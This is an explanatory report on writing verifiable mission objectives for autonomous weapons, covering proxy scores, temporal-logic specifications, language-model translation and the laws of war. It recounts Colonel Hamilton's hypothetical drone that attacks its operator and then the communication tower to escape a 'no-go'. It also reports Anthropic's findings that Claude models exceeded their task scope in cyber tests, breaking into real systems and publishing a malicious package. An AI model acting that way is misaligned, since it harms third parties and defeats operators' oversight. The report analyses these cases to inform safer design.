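A designer can put a limit into a planner as a ban or as a penalty in its cost function. With a ban on leaving the area, the planner discards every plan that crosses the boundary. If crossing instead loses 50 points and destroying a radar earns 100, the planner will cross whenever it expects to destroy a radar by doing so. Pinto warns that designers commonly rely on the shape of cost functions to keep a system safe. That makes verification hard, because someone must check that the resulting plan is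 valid under all conditions and for every goal that might apply.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each picture the system can form. Programmers can write one by hand, and a planner can compute one. A learned policy is usually a neural network, and reinforcement learning adjusts its many internal numbers, mostly in simulation. In flight, it can turn the current picture into an action many times a second without having to compare plans. However, an engineer can't see which alternatives it rejected or why, as they could with a planner. Its actions are also hard to predict in situations unlike those it was trained on. Designers can combine methods, for instance by letting a learned policy propose actions and having hand-written code block any that would break a limit.

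### When a score stands in for the objective

Planners and learned policies need something measurable to optimise. Nobody can measure during the flight whether transport aircraft will cross safely the next morning, so the designer picks a stand-in, such as the number of reported radars destroyed. A system can do well on the stand-in without achieving what the commander wanted.

Suppose the aircraft earns 1 point for each vehicle that it classifies as a hostile radar and destroys, with no deduction for uncertainty. It uses the classifier from the earlier example, whose reports are right 16 per cent of the time. One policy attacks the first two vehicles reported. Another looks again at each candidate, and finds time for only one attack, on a vehicle that is a hostile radar with 95 per cent probability. If every attack destroys its target, the expected results are:

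| Policy | Score | Hostile radars destroyed | Other vehicles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the first two reported | 2 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Look again, then attack one | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The hasty policy scores twice as high as the careful one, even though the careful one destroys about three times as many radars and far fewer other vehicles. Training on this score would favor the hasty policy.

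The obvious repair is to deduct points for wrong attacks. With the earlier deduction of 100 points, the hasty policy scores about −168 and the careful one about −4, but a policy that never attacks scores 0 and beats both. That is a fault if the commander would accept a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle. The deduction also requires knowing what each target really was. A simulator records which trucks were really radars, but in flight the aircraft has only its own estimate, so an overconfident classifier makes wrong attacks look worthwhile again.

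### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

The best-known story about a weapon pursuing a score comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton described a simulated drone tasked with destroying missile sites, subject to a human's final "go" or "no-go". Because training had reinforced destroying the sites, the drone responded to a "no-go" by attacking the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

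None of this happened, even in a simulation. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had described a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* also quotes Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment". Hamilton still thought the example illustrated real challenges, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

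Suppose ten missile sites are worth 1 point each and the operator refuses strikes on four of them. A drone that obeys scores 6, while one that kills the operator and then destroys all ten sites scores 10. A 20-point penalty for killing the operator lowers the second score to −10, but a drone that destroys the tower instead still scores 10. The story's point about scores is therefore sound, because a penalty for one bad method leaves every other method as attractive as before.

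The story also depends on an odd design, in which the drone treats silence as permission. In the society's original summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, the human gives the "final go/no go". If the drone could fire only after a "go", cutting off the operator would leave it without permission to attack any remaining site, and it would score higher by obeying. The drone must also be able to choose people and towers as targets, and its software must have learned that removing them stops the refusals. A designer can exclude each of these features. Because the drone's behaviour was made up, it is not evidence of how often real systems act this way.

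### Agents that went beyond their task

Better evidence now comes from AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and they did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

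One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target, because it could reach the company's systems and the name resembled the fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, which shows why designers should provide a way to give up.

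Anthropic attributes the conduct to "biased reasoning", in which the models read evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to "recklessness" in pursuing the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. Unlike Hamilton's drone, which turned on the people supervising it, the models kept working on their assigned task with too little regard for whom it harmed.

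Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real one.

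How far these findings apply to weapons depends on the software inside them. Claude could issue any command that a computer accepts, and it improvised steps that nobody had listed. A planner with a short list of permitted actions cannot improvise, although it can still pick the wrong truck. The models also ran without their usual safeguards, under instructions to attack something, and with nobody approving each step. The figures of 80 and 30 per cent are therefore not estimates of how often an armed aircraft would exceed its order. The findings apply most directly to a language model that turns a commander's words into tasks, as an orchestrator might. But much simpler systems could also make Opus 4.7's mistake of attacking something real because it matched a description.

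### Mission autonomy and flight autonomy

The US Air Force has separated decision-making software from flight software in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The flight software, called flight autonomy, is closely linked to the aircraft's safety-critical controls. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, describes it in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe". The decision-making software, called mission autonomy, turns the human's direction into commands for the flight software. A government-owned standard defines the connection between the two, so the Air Force can combine any compliant mission software with any compliant aircraft.

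Two aircraft first flew with separate mission software in February 2026. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick directed a General Atomics YFQ-42A for more than four hours, interpreting commands from an operator on the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind, then switched to Anduril's own Lattice in flight. Anduril reported that both programs completed the same test points.

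The separation makes part of the assurance easier. The magazine reports that companies can update the mission software without worrying about the safety of the aircraft, because the flight software and the connection stay the same. Evidence that the aircraft flies safely therefore remains useful after an update, but evidence about the choices under OBJECTIVE may not, since the update can change any of them. An aircraft can fly safely and still go to the wrong truck. The mid-air switch showed that the connection works, but not that Hivemind and Lattice would select the same target.

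Pilots have given these systems orders at several levels. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a test in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone to adjust waypoints, fly combat air patrols and carry out simulated engagements. Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave "high-level directives" to an Anduril CCA in October. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* calls CCAs semi-autonomous and promises a human in the loop "for all critical decisions". If those decisions include every attack, CCAs would fall outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

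In July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Mixing real weapons with simulated targets is a sensible way to test, but the Claude incidents suggest that the software should receive an explicit signal of what is simulated, so that it never has to infer this from its surroundings.

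The Air Force also wants to know why the software acts as it does. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with CCAs, hopes to ask a large language model after each flight why the software made the choices it did. Anthropic reported in July that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and in September it regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. Jensen's unit would therefore need to check the language model's explanations against the recorded inputs and actions.

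The largest trial so far is just beginning. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown to Florida for the Emerald Flag exercise. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the experimental unit expects to learn, among other things, whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works properly, which suggests that a person will designate the targets. The Air Force has already ordered both types into production and aims for at least 500 CCAs by 2032.

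### One objective for several vehicles

In November, Hivemind also flew CCAs in formation for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Hivemind had flown two Navy target drones together in December 2025. A Navy official said that flight laid the foundation for autonomous mission planning "in the future" (NAVAIR, 2026), so people presumably still did much of the planning. Flying together is also easier to check than dividing up an objective, because the positions of the aircraft show whether they kept formation.

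If four aircraft receive OBJECTIVE and each obeys the limit of two attacks, the group may make eight attacks. The limit has to apply to the group, but no aircraft can reliably count the others' attacks when an enemy is jamming the radio. Pinto's specification language helps to state this problem because it records what each member of a group knows separately. "Aircraft A knows that the group has made two attacks" can be true while the same statement about aircraft B is false, in which case B might make a third attack.

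One solution is to issue two attack permissions before take-off, which aircraft can pass to each other but never copy. An aircraft without a permission cannot attack. If an aircraft disappears while holding one, the others must treat that permission as used, because the missing aircraft may only have lost its radio. The group may then make fewer attacks than the commander allowed, but never more. The rule for search areas can be looser. The others can take over the missing aircraft's quarter of the area, because if it is still flying, the only harm is that two aircraft search the same ground.

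Sharing reports also creates a risk that aircraft will mistake repeated or similar observations for independent evidence. With the classifier from the earlier example, one report of a hostile radar has a 16 per cent chance of being right. If a second aircraft reports the same truck and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. But if the second aircraft is only relaying the first one's report, the chance is still 16 per cent. Two aircraft with the same software and a similar view may also make the same mistake. The group therefore needs a requirement that every report includes its origin, and that no aircraft counts one observation twice or treats similar observations as independent without evidence that they are.

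## Writing a mission objective as a checkable specification

Engineers can interpret the same English order differently, and software cannot check it directly. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot that "shall visit the kitchen and the office", which doesn't settle whether the kitchen comes first. Engineers remove this ambiguity by rewriting the order in a formal language, whose rules fix the meaning of every sentence. They can do this for OBJECTIVE, but the aircraft's software cannot check every part of the result.

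### From an order to a formula

The engineer starts by listing the basic statements that the specification will use. Each must be either true or false at any moment. For OBJECTIVE they could be:

- *attack*: the aircraft is releasing a weapon.
- *inside*: the aircraft and its target are in the area.
- *in-time*: less than two hours have passed since the search began.
- *under-cap*: the aircraft has made fewer than two earlier attacks.
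- *radar*: the target is a hostile mobile radar vehicle.
- *searched-1* to *searched-400*: the camera has covered that square kilometre at the required image quality.

The list already resolves some ambiguities in the order. For example, the two-hour limit now applies to a missile's release, not its impact.

Next, the engineer divides time into short steps, perhaps a tenth of a second each. A flight becomes a long sequence of steps, and each statement is true or false at every one. Temporal logic is a formal language for saying what must always, never or eventually happen in such a sequence. The most common version for robots is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use for robot instructions. Besides "not", "and" and "or", it has these main operators:

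| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* → *q* | If *p* is true now, *q* is true now |
| X *p* | *p* is true at the next step |
| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later step ("eventually") |
| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later step ("always") |
| *p* U *q* | *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that ("until") |

The engineer can now write OBJECTIVE as one formula:

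G (*attack* → (*inside* and *in-time* and *under-cap* and *radar*)) and F *searched-1* and … and F *searched-400*

The part that begins with G contains the prohibitions. An aircraft that never attacks satisfies it, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The parts that begin with F require the aircraft to search, so an aircraft that circles with its sensors off does not satisfy them.

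F sets no deadline, so an aircraft that searched the last square after nine hours would still satisfy the formula. The engineer can fix this by writing F (*searched-1* and *in-time*), and so on for each square. Schön and colleagues do something similar for an unarmed mine rover that must leave a blast zone within 60 seconds. They add a statement that becomes true when the time is up, and require the rover to be out before then.

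LTL also has no way to count. The statement *under-cap* relies on a counter elsewhere in the software, and the formula is only as good as that counter. The engineer could instead write the limit out in full:

not F (*attack* and X F (*attack* and X F *attack*))

This means the aircraft attacks at no more than two steps. Each additional attack the commander allows adds another layer of brackets, and people soon misread them.

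### The wanted formula and the one the software can check

Menghi and colleagues define a statement about the environment as true exactly when the condition it describes holds. Read that way, *radar* is a world condition, and the commander wants this part of the formula to be true:

WANTED: G (*attack* → *radar*)

The aircraft's software cannot evaluate *radar*. It has only a system estimate, so it can check only this:

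CHECKED: G (*attack* → *radar-estimate*)

Here *radar-estimate* means that the software has classified the target as a hostile mobile radar vehicle. A simple program on board can enforce CHECKED by blocking every weapon release for which *radar-estimate* is false. If the program works, CHECKED is true on every flight, but WANTED may not be. If 95 per cent of the classifier's reports are right and its errors are independent, WANTED is true on about 90 per cent of flights with two attacks. With the earlier classifier, whose reports were right 16 per cent of the time, the figure is below 3 per cent.

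To get from CHECKED to WANTED, the engineer also needs it to be true that

G ((*attack* and *radar-estimate*) → *radar*),

or in words, that the estimate is right whenever the aircraft attacks. Logic cannot supply this. It is a claim about the sensors, the classifier and the vehicles in the area, and the most that evidence can show is that it holds with a certain probability under certain conditions.

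The statement *inside* has the same problem, since the aircraft only estimates positions, but the engineer can solve it. If those estimates are never off by more than 100 m, the software can shrink the area by 100 m on every side. Whenever this stricter check passes, the aircraft and the target are inside the original area. The engineer can't add a similar margin for *radar*, because a classifier's mistakes aren't measurable distances. Requiring more evidence makes wrong attacks rarer but doesn't rule them out.

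Readers can easily overlook the difference between a condition and the system's estimate of it when both have the same name. One rule for Schön and colleagues' mine rover is G (*person* → *hold*), which requires the rover to hold still when a person is nearby. In their system, *person* is a sensor reading. If the sensor misses a miner, the reading is false and the rover can keep driving without breaking the rule. A specification for a weapon should therefore name the condition and the estimate separately, include a formula for each, and state what evidence is supposed to connect the two.

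### The Naval Postgraduate School's method

A group at the US Naval Postgraduate School has developed a way of writing missions that officers can read without learning temporal logic. Its main members are Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee. In the 1990s they built an unmanned submarine, Phoenix, whose software deduced what to do from rules and facts. All its missions in the water succeeded, but the group had no general way to prove beforehand that a mission was correct. They later replaced deduction with a fixed plan that people can check completely.

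*Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a planner assembles a mission from tasks that people already trust the vehicle to perform, such as searching an area or returning to base. Each task can succeed, fail, or stop because the vehicle is about to violate a constraint, and the planner specifies what happens next in each case. A constraint can apply to one task or to the whole mission, and it must be a test with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the vehicle is staying at least 1,000 m from every ship it detects.

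OBJECTIVE might look like this in the group's format:

| Task | After success | After failure | If a constraint stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a hostile radar | Task 2 | Task 5 | Task 5 |
| 2. Attack it | Task 3 | Task 3 | Task 3 |
| 3. Find another hostile radar | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 5 |
| 4. Attack it | Task 5 | Task 5 | Task 5 |
| 5. Return to base | End | Abort | Abort |

Before launch, a person rehearses the mission by playing the part of the vehicle. The program announces a task, the person enters one of the three outcomes, and the program announces the next task. The group forbids loops at this level, so the number of possible runs is finite. The table allows 51 runs, which one person could go through in an afternoon. Rehearsal would reveal a flaw in the table, which is that if a constraint stops task 2 before the aircraft fires, the aircraft goes on to task 3 and can make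 only one attack, although the commander allowed two.

Software also checks the mission against an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a field and the relations they can have. The ontology's rules require a mission to start with exactly one task and allow at most one next task for each outcome. A vehicle may take on the mission only if it can perform every task and detect every constraint. If a planner adds the constraint "hold fire if the crew surrenders" and the aircraft has no listed ability to detect surrender, the mission fails the check. The software can detect that an ability is missing from the list, but people write the list, and the software cannot detect a false entry.

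The method assumes that the vehicle can perform each task, tell whether it has succeeded, and recognise a constraint before breaking it. The group accepts that nobody can rehearse everything that happens inside a task. A search involves loops and can encounter any terrain, so the group relies on a time limit, after which an unfinished search counts as a failure. These assumptions are easier to accept at sea. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, list the scarcity of civilians under water as an advantage of their approach. When their vehicle meets a doubtful case, such as an enemy submarine fleeing into a marine reserve, it abandons the mission or refers the decision to a commander.

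The difficult part of OBJECTIVE is hidden in task 1, which succeeds when the classifier reports a hostile radar. If it misidentifies a television van as one, the mission continues along one of the 51 rehearsed runs, and the aircraft attacks the van.

The group studied a similar case in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), which applies the method to four naval missions: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, protecting a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to a warship's radio signals that come from a hospital ship because of an enemy trick. In the last mission, the condition "the vehicle detects a warship's signals" is true even though the ship is not a warship, so vehicles that react to the signals alone attack the hospital ship. In the safer version, the vehicles compare the signals with other information about the ship,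 and a person must authorise any lethal force. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means that in the method's hardest case the vehicles no longer engage targets without further human input, and so do not act as autonomous weapons.

According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* project page, validated orders can give commanders confidence that unmanned systems will do what they are told and nothing they are forbidden to do. The ontology and the rehearsal justify confidence that the orders are complete and consistent, but confidence in the vehicle has to come from evidence about each task. The 2020 report, funded by the weapons maker Raytheon, acknowledged that the group still had to demonstrate the full method on all the missions.

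### Mission patterns and structured English

Many missions contain the same few requirements, so engineers can reuse formulas that others have already checked. Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns from them. Each pattern pairs a common requirement, such as visiting places in sequence, with a formula that has blanks for the places. The patterns could produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing specifications, or 92 per cent.

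Patterns help because plausible formulas are often wrong. Someone who wants a robot to visit the kitchen and then the office may write F (*kitchen* and F *office*). That formula is also true if the robot goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. The correct version adds (not *office*) U *kitchen*, which requires the robot to stay out of the office until it reaches the kitchen.

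The same mistake would be more serious in a weapon. Suppose a commander wants the aircraft to take a second look before attacking, and the engineer writes F (*second-look* and F *attack*). This formula would allow the aircraft to attack without a second look, as long as it later took one and attacked again. Adding (not *attack*) U *second-look* prevents this for the first attack, but not for the next one. Both parts also require a second look, and the F part requires an attack, so an aircraft that found nothing to attack would violate the specification. The engineer should therefore drop the F part and replace U with a "weak until", which is also satisfied if the aircraft never attacks. Published collections differ on which operator to use. Schön and colleagues' version of this pattern uses the ordinary "until", while an older catalogue that they cite uses the weak one.

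NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets people write requirements in restricted English. The writer fills in fields for when the requirement applies, which component it concerns, the timing and the required response, and FRET converts the sentence into temporal logic. For example, an engineer could write "In search mode the aircraft shall always satisfy inside_area". The timing field offers choices such as "always", "eventually" and "within 10 seconds", so the writer can see that they differ.

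Both methods work well for the boundary, the time limit and the sequence of events in OBJECTIVE, but neither helps with "hostile radar". A pattern has a blank for the term and FRET accepts it as a name, but someone still has to define it and connect it to a sensor's output.

### Whether anything can meet the specification

A precise specification may still be impossible to meet. A specification is satisfiable if at least one possible flight would make it true. It is realizable if the aircraft can make it true regardless of the weather and what the enemy and everyone else do. The requirement F *radar-destroyed* is satisfiable because a flight may find and destroy a radar, but it is not realizable because the area may contain no radar. This is one reason to specify a duty to search rather than a duty to destroy.

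A formula can also require more than the aircraft can do. One pass over the whole area takes the full two hours, and the 19 turns between its 20 strips add a minute each, for a total of 139 minutes. If the specification requires only 80 per cent of the squares, the search takes 111 minutes, leaving nine minutes, enough for only one six-minute second look. A commander who wants more second looks must accept a less complete search or give the aircraft more time.

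Software that examined only the formula would miss this, because the formula doesn't include speed or turns. The check also needs a model of the vehicle. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses software that divides a robot's possible positions into a finite number of cells and searches for a controller (a rule for choosing movements) that makes the formula true. The software found a controller for 97.27 per cent of the correctly translated orders of the kind it supports, and every controller it found met its specification.

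That success rate would probably be lower for OBJECTIVE. Bayat and colleagues had already removed orders that conflicted with the robot's map, such as an order to be in the blue and green regions at once when they don't overlap. The coloured regions are also fixed, while a radar vehicle can drive away or hide.

### Letting operators state goals without logic

A model checker is a program that automatically searches every state of a model for violations of a specification, which users normally have to write in temporal logic. *An Interface for Verification and Validation of Unmanned Systems Mission Planning* (2019) describes an interface that lets operators give their goals and constraints to a model checker without learning the logic. In an experiment, people planned missions more accurately with the tool but took longer, and they did not report a different workload. The extra time is acceptable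 before a flight, but it could matter more if a commander has to change the order during one.

The most common approach now is to have a language model translate ordinary English into LTL. Schön and colleagues tested two leading models and their own small translator, which runs on the robot, on three sets of instructions. They counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula.

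| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Sentences with unfamiliar, nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands to the mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The mine rover's commands gave the best results. They use a fixed list of 36 basic statements and combine at most three requirements from eleven families. This suggests a force should limit its operators to a small vocabulary instead of accepting any sentence. Even so, the best model mistranslated about 17 of the 599 commands.

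The small translator is less accurate, but a vehicle can use it when an enemy is jamming the radio. It answers a series of multiple-choice questions about the order, and a fixed program turns the answers into a formula, so the result is always valid LTL. If the answers determine no part of a formula, the program returns "true", which would be dangerous in a weapon because any behaviour satisfies it. Schön and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, and "true" was never the intended formula in their tests. A weapon that cannot translate an order should reject it or ask for another.

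Bayat and colleagues built a harder test, with 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69 per cent correctly when the prompt included examples. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but the length of the English sentence mattered much less, so a short order can be harder to translate than a long one. Some of the errors came from the English sentences themselves. When reviewers rewrote 29 per cent of the machine-written paraphrases, the average success rate rose by about ten percentage points.

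The same model's success rate was only 48 per cent when the sentences described tasks for a particular robot instead of making abstract statements. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, likewise found that accuracy dropped severely when the translator also had to connect words to conditions in the world, as it always must for an order like OBJECTIVE.

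A translated formula can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) reports that 93.7 per cent of its system's formulas were valid LTL, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning. Quansah and Bonnah also checked whether each formula was satisfiable and whether it was trivial, meaning true of every possible behaviour. Of all the outputs, 86.2 per cent passed every check, so at least two thirds of those that passed were wrong. Many errors concern the structure of the formula. When Schön and colleagues trained a version of their translator on fewer examples, 96 per cent of its errors on nested formulas were wrong arrangements of operators.

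People therefore need to review the translation. Bayat and colleagues' system uses fixed rules to turn the formula back into English and prompts the user to confirm the result before it builds a controller. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, instead have the language model explain which phrase became which part of the formula. Fixed rules seem safer because their output depends only on the formula, whereas a model's explanation can match the order but misdescribe the formula. Bayat and colleagues leave measuring the benefit of user confirmation to future work. Confirmation would not reveal the difference between WANTED and CHECKED, since both would probably be translated back as "never attack anything except a hostile radar".

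### Three vague orders

OBJECTIVE is fairly precise for a military order. Commanders also use verbs such as "defend" and "suppress", and add conditions such as "avoid unnecessary damage".

Take "defend the bridge". The pattern for reacting to an event gives G (*bridge-attacked* → F *attacker-stopped*). Whether an approaching vehicle is attacking depends partly on its crew's intentions, so *bridge-attacked* is another estimate. The formula is also not realizable, because the enemy can send more attackers than the system can stop. An engineer might add an assumption:

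G *at-most-four-attackers* → G (*bridge-attacked* → F *attacker-stopped*)

If a fifth attacker appears, the assumption is false and the whole formula is true, whatever the system does next. Any prohibitions, such as never attacking civilians, must therefore not depend on the assumption, or they would stop applying once it fails. The Naval Postgraduate School's format requires every task to have an end, which "defend" lacks, so the planner would have to set a time limit and decide what the system does if the bridge falls.

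"Suppress the radars" usually means keeping them from working for a limited time, such as while transport aircraft cross the area. This gives G (*crossing* → not *transmitting*), which is closer to something a sensor can measure, though a sensor may miss a weak signal. But the formula is also true if the radar crews switch off for their own reasons. LTL describes what happens during a flight and not what causes it, so this formula alone can't establish whether the weapon worked. Jamming the radars during the crossing and destroying all of them beforehand both satisfy the formula, so a commander who would accept only one of these has to specify which.

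"Avoid unnecessary damage" is the hardest of these orders to write down. A translator that recognised only the "avoid" pattern could produce G (not *damage*), which would forbid every attack. Whether damage is unnecessary depends on what other attacks the aircraft could have made, perhaps later or with a smaller weapon. An LTL formula cannot express that comparison because it is evaluated on one flight at a time. A planner could not enter the phrase as a constraint in the Naval Postgraduate School's format either, because the format requires a yes-or-no test.

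The engineer can only replace the commander's phrase with something measurable, such as a ban on attacks within 100 m of any building that the aircraft detects. Software can check this rule, but the rule no longer means what the commander said, because it permits an attack 110 m from a full hospital and forbids one 90 m from an empty barn.

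## Turning the laws of war and a commander's limits into requirements

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, governs attacks through three principles rather than through easily checked distances, such as a ban on attacks within 100 m of a building. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack require attackers to check their targets, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel an attack when new facts make it unlawful. The fullest treaty statement of these principles is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the three principles as customary law.

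The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A designer therefore has to work out what the aircraft must do so that its users comply with the law. The legal standard still differs from the engineering one. Whether a commander acted lawfully depends on the information they reasonably had, so an attack on the wrong truck may be lawful if the mistake was reasonable, even though it violates WANTED, the formula under which the aircraft never attacks anything except a hostile radar. A commander who launches the aircraft without asking how often it errs may break the law even if the aircraft happens to hit a hostile radar.

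### Distinction

Under Protocol I, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. An army radar qualifies by nature. A civilian bus qualifies only by use, while it carries troops, and may be carrying civilians again by the time a missile arrives. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives this example in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature. OBJECTIVE would meet that restriction, but an order to attack "vehicles supporting the enemy" would not.

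The designer also has to specify what counts as doubt. The protocol requires attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, and it has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Software needs numerical thresholds for doubt, which the designer has to choose because they can't be derived from the protocol. The designer could reuse the thresholds already needed for an attack, such as a 99 per cent probability and an image no more than 30 seconds old, and also forbid an attack when two sources disagree.

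Suppose the radar's crew climb out and raise their hands. The protocol forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender and who neither fight nor try to escape. Their empty vehicle is still a military objective, so an aircraft that classifies only vehicles could still fire at it, and the missile would kill the crew. The designer could require the aircraft to hold fire while anyone within the blast radius shows a listed sign of surrender, though people may surrender in ways the list omits. The specification must also require images sharp enough to show raised hands, since otherwise the aircraft could comply by flying too high to detect anyone.

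The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating the laws of war, including violations against wounded and surrendering soldiers. It proposes banning systems that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people.

Wounded soldiers raise a different problem. A vehicle that an army uses only for medical transport has special legal protection. An ordinary military vehicle does not gain that protection by carrying casualties, although the law forbids making the casualties themselves the object of attack. If the crew load two stretchers into a radar vehicle and close the doors, it looks the same from the air as before. The aircraft would have to remember the loading. For each vehicle that it tracks, the designer could write

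G (*wounded-loaded* → ((not *attack*) W *wounded-unloaded*)),

where W is the weak "until". This is stricter than the law, which does not protect every such vehicle. It also fails if the aircraft loses the vehicle behind some trees and later records it as a new one.

### Proportionality

If the radar stands beside a clinic, the radar is a lawful target and the clinic is not. A designer might limit the civilian harm like this:

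G (*attack* → *expected-civilian-deaths* ≤ 1)

Say an attack has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the clinic, 30 people are inside, and a hit would kill a third of them. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 30 × 1/3 = 1, so the software permits the attack. But the aircraft can't count people through a roof, so the figure of 30 comes from a database or a guess. If the clinic took in 60 more patients that morning, the expected number of deaths is actually 3.

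The right limit also depends on the military advantage, which can change during a battle. Destroying the radar matters because transport aircraft have to cross the area the next morning. If the commander sends them by another route, one expected civilian death may become excessive, even though the attacking aircraft's sensors detect no change. The designer can have the permission to risk civilian harm expire when the commander cancels the crossing. Because the enemy may jam the cancellation message, the permission should also expire if the attacking aircraft receives no new confirmation within a set time.

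Software could weigh civilian lives against military advantage itself only if someone supplied an exchange rate between them, and no treaty contains one. American forces have used a threshold, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", above which a more senior commander had to approve a strike. This determined who made the judgement but did not replace it. Counting expected deaths also requires a legal decision, because the protocol's wording on proportionality mentions only civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether attackers must also count wounded or surrendered soldiers.

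### Precautions in attack

Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The designer has to specify which new facts should stop an attack, how quickly the system must respond, and how late it can still stop the attack.

If a missile takes 40 seconds to arrive, the aircraft can steer it away until 10 seconds before impact, and the software updates its assessment every 5 seconds, the system may miss any change in the last 15 seconds. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 200 m, and a patient walking out of the clinic covers about 20 m. The designer could require that no civilian vehicle is moving within 200 m of the blast area at launch, and that the aircraft has an empty place to divert the missile to. The aircraft must also be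 able to divert the missile if the radar crew surrender or load a stretcher after launch.

On its own, the word "apparent" would leave a loophole, because an aircraft that stopped observing a target would collect no new evidence about it. But the protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, a duty the UN mission found the United States had neglected at Minab. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. If the aircraft has nine minutes to spare and each second look takes six, it can re-examine only one of four candidates. The designer therefore needs a rule for the other three, and the safest is to hold fire.

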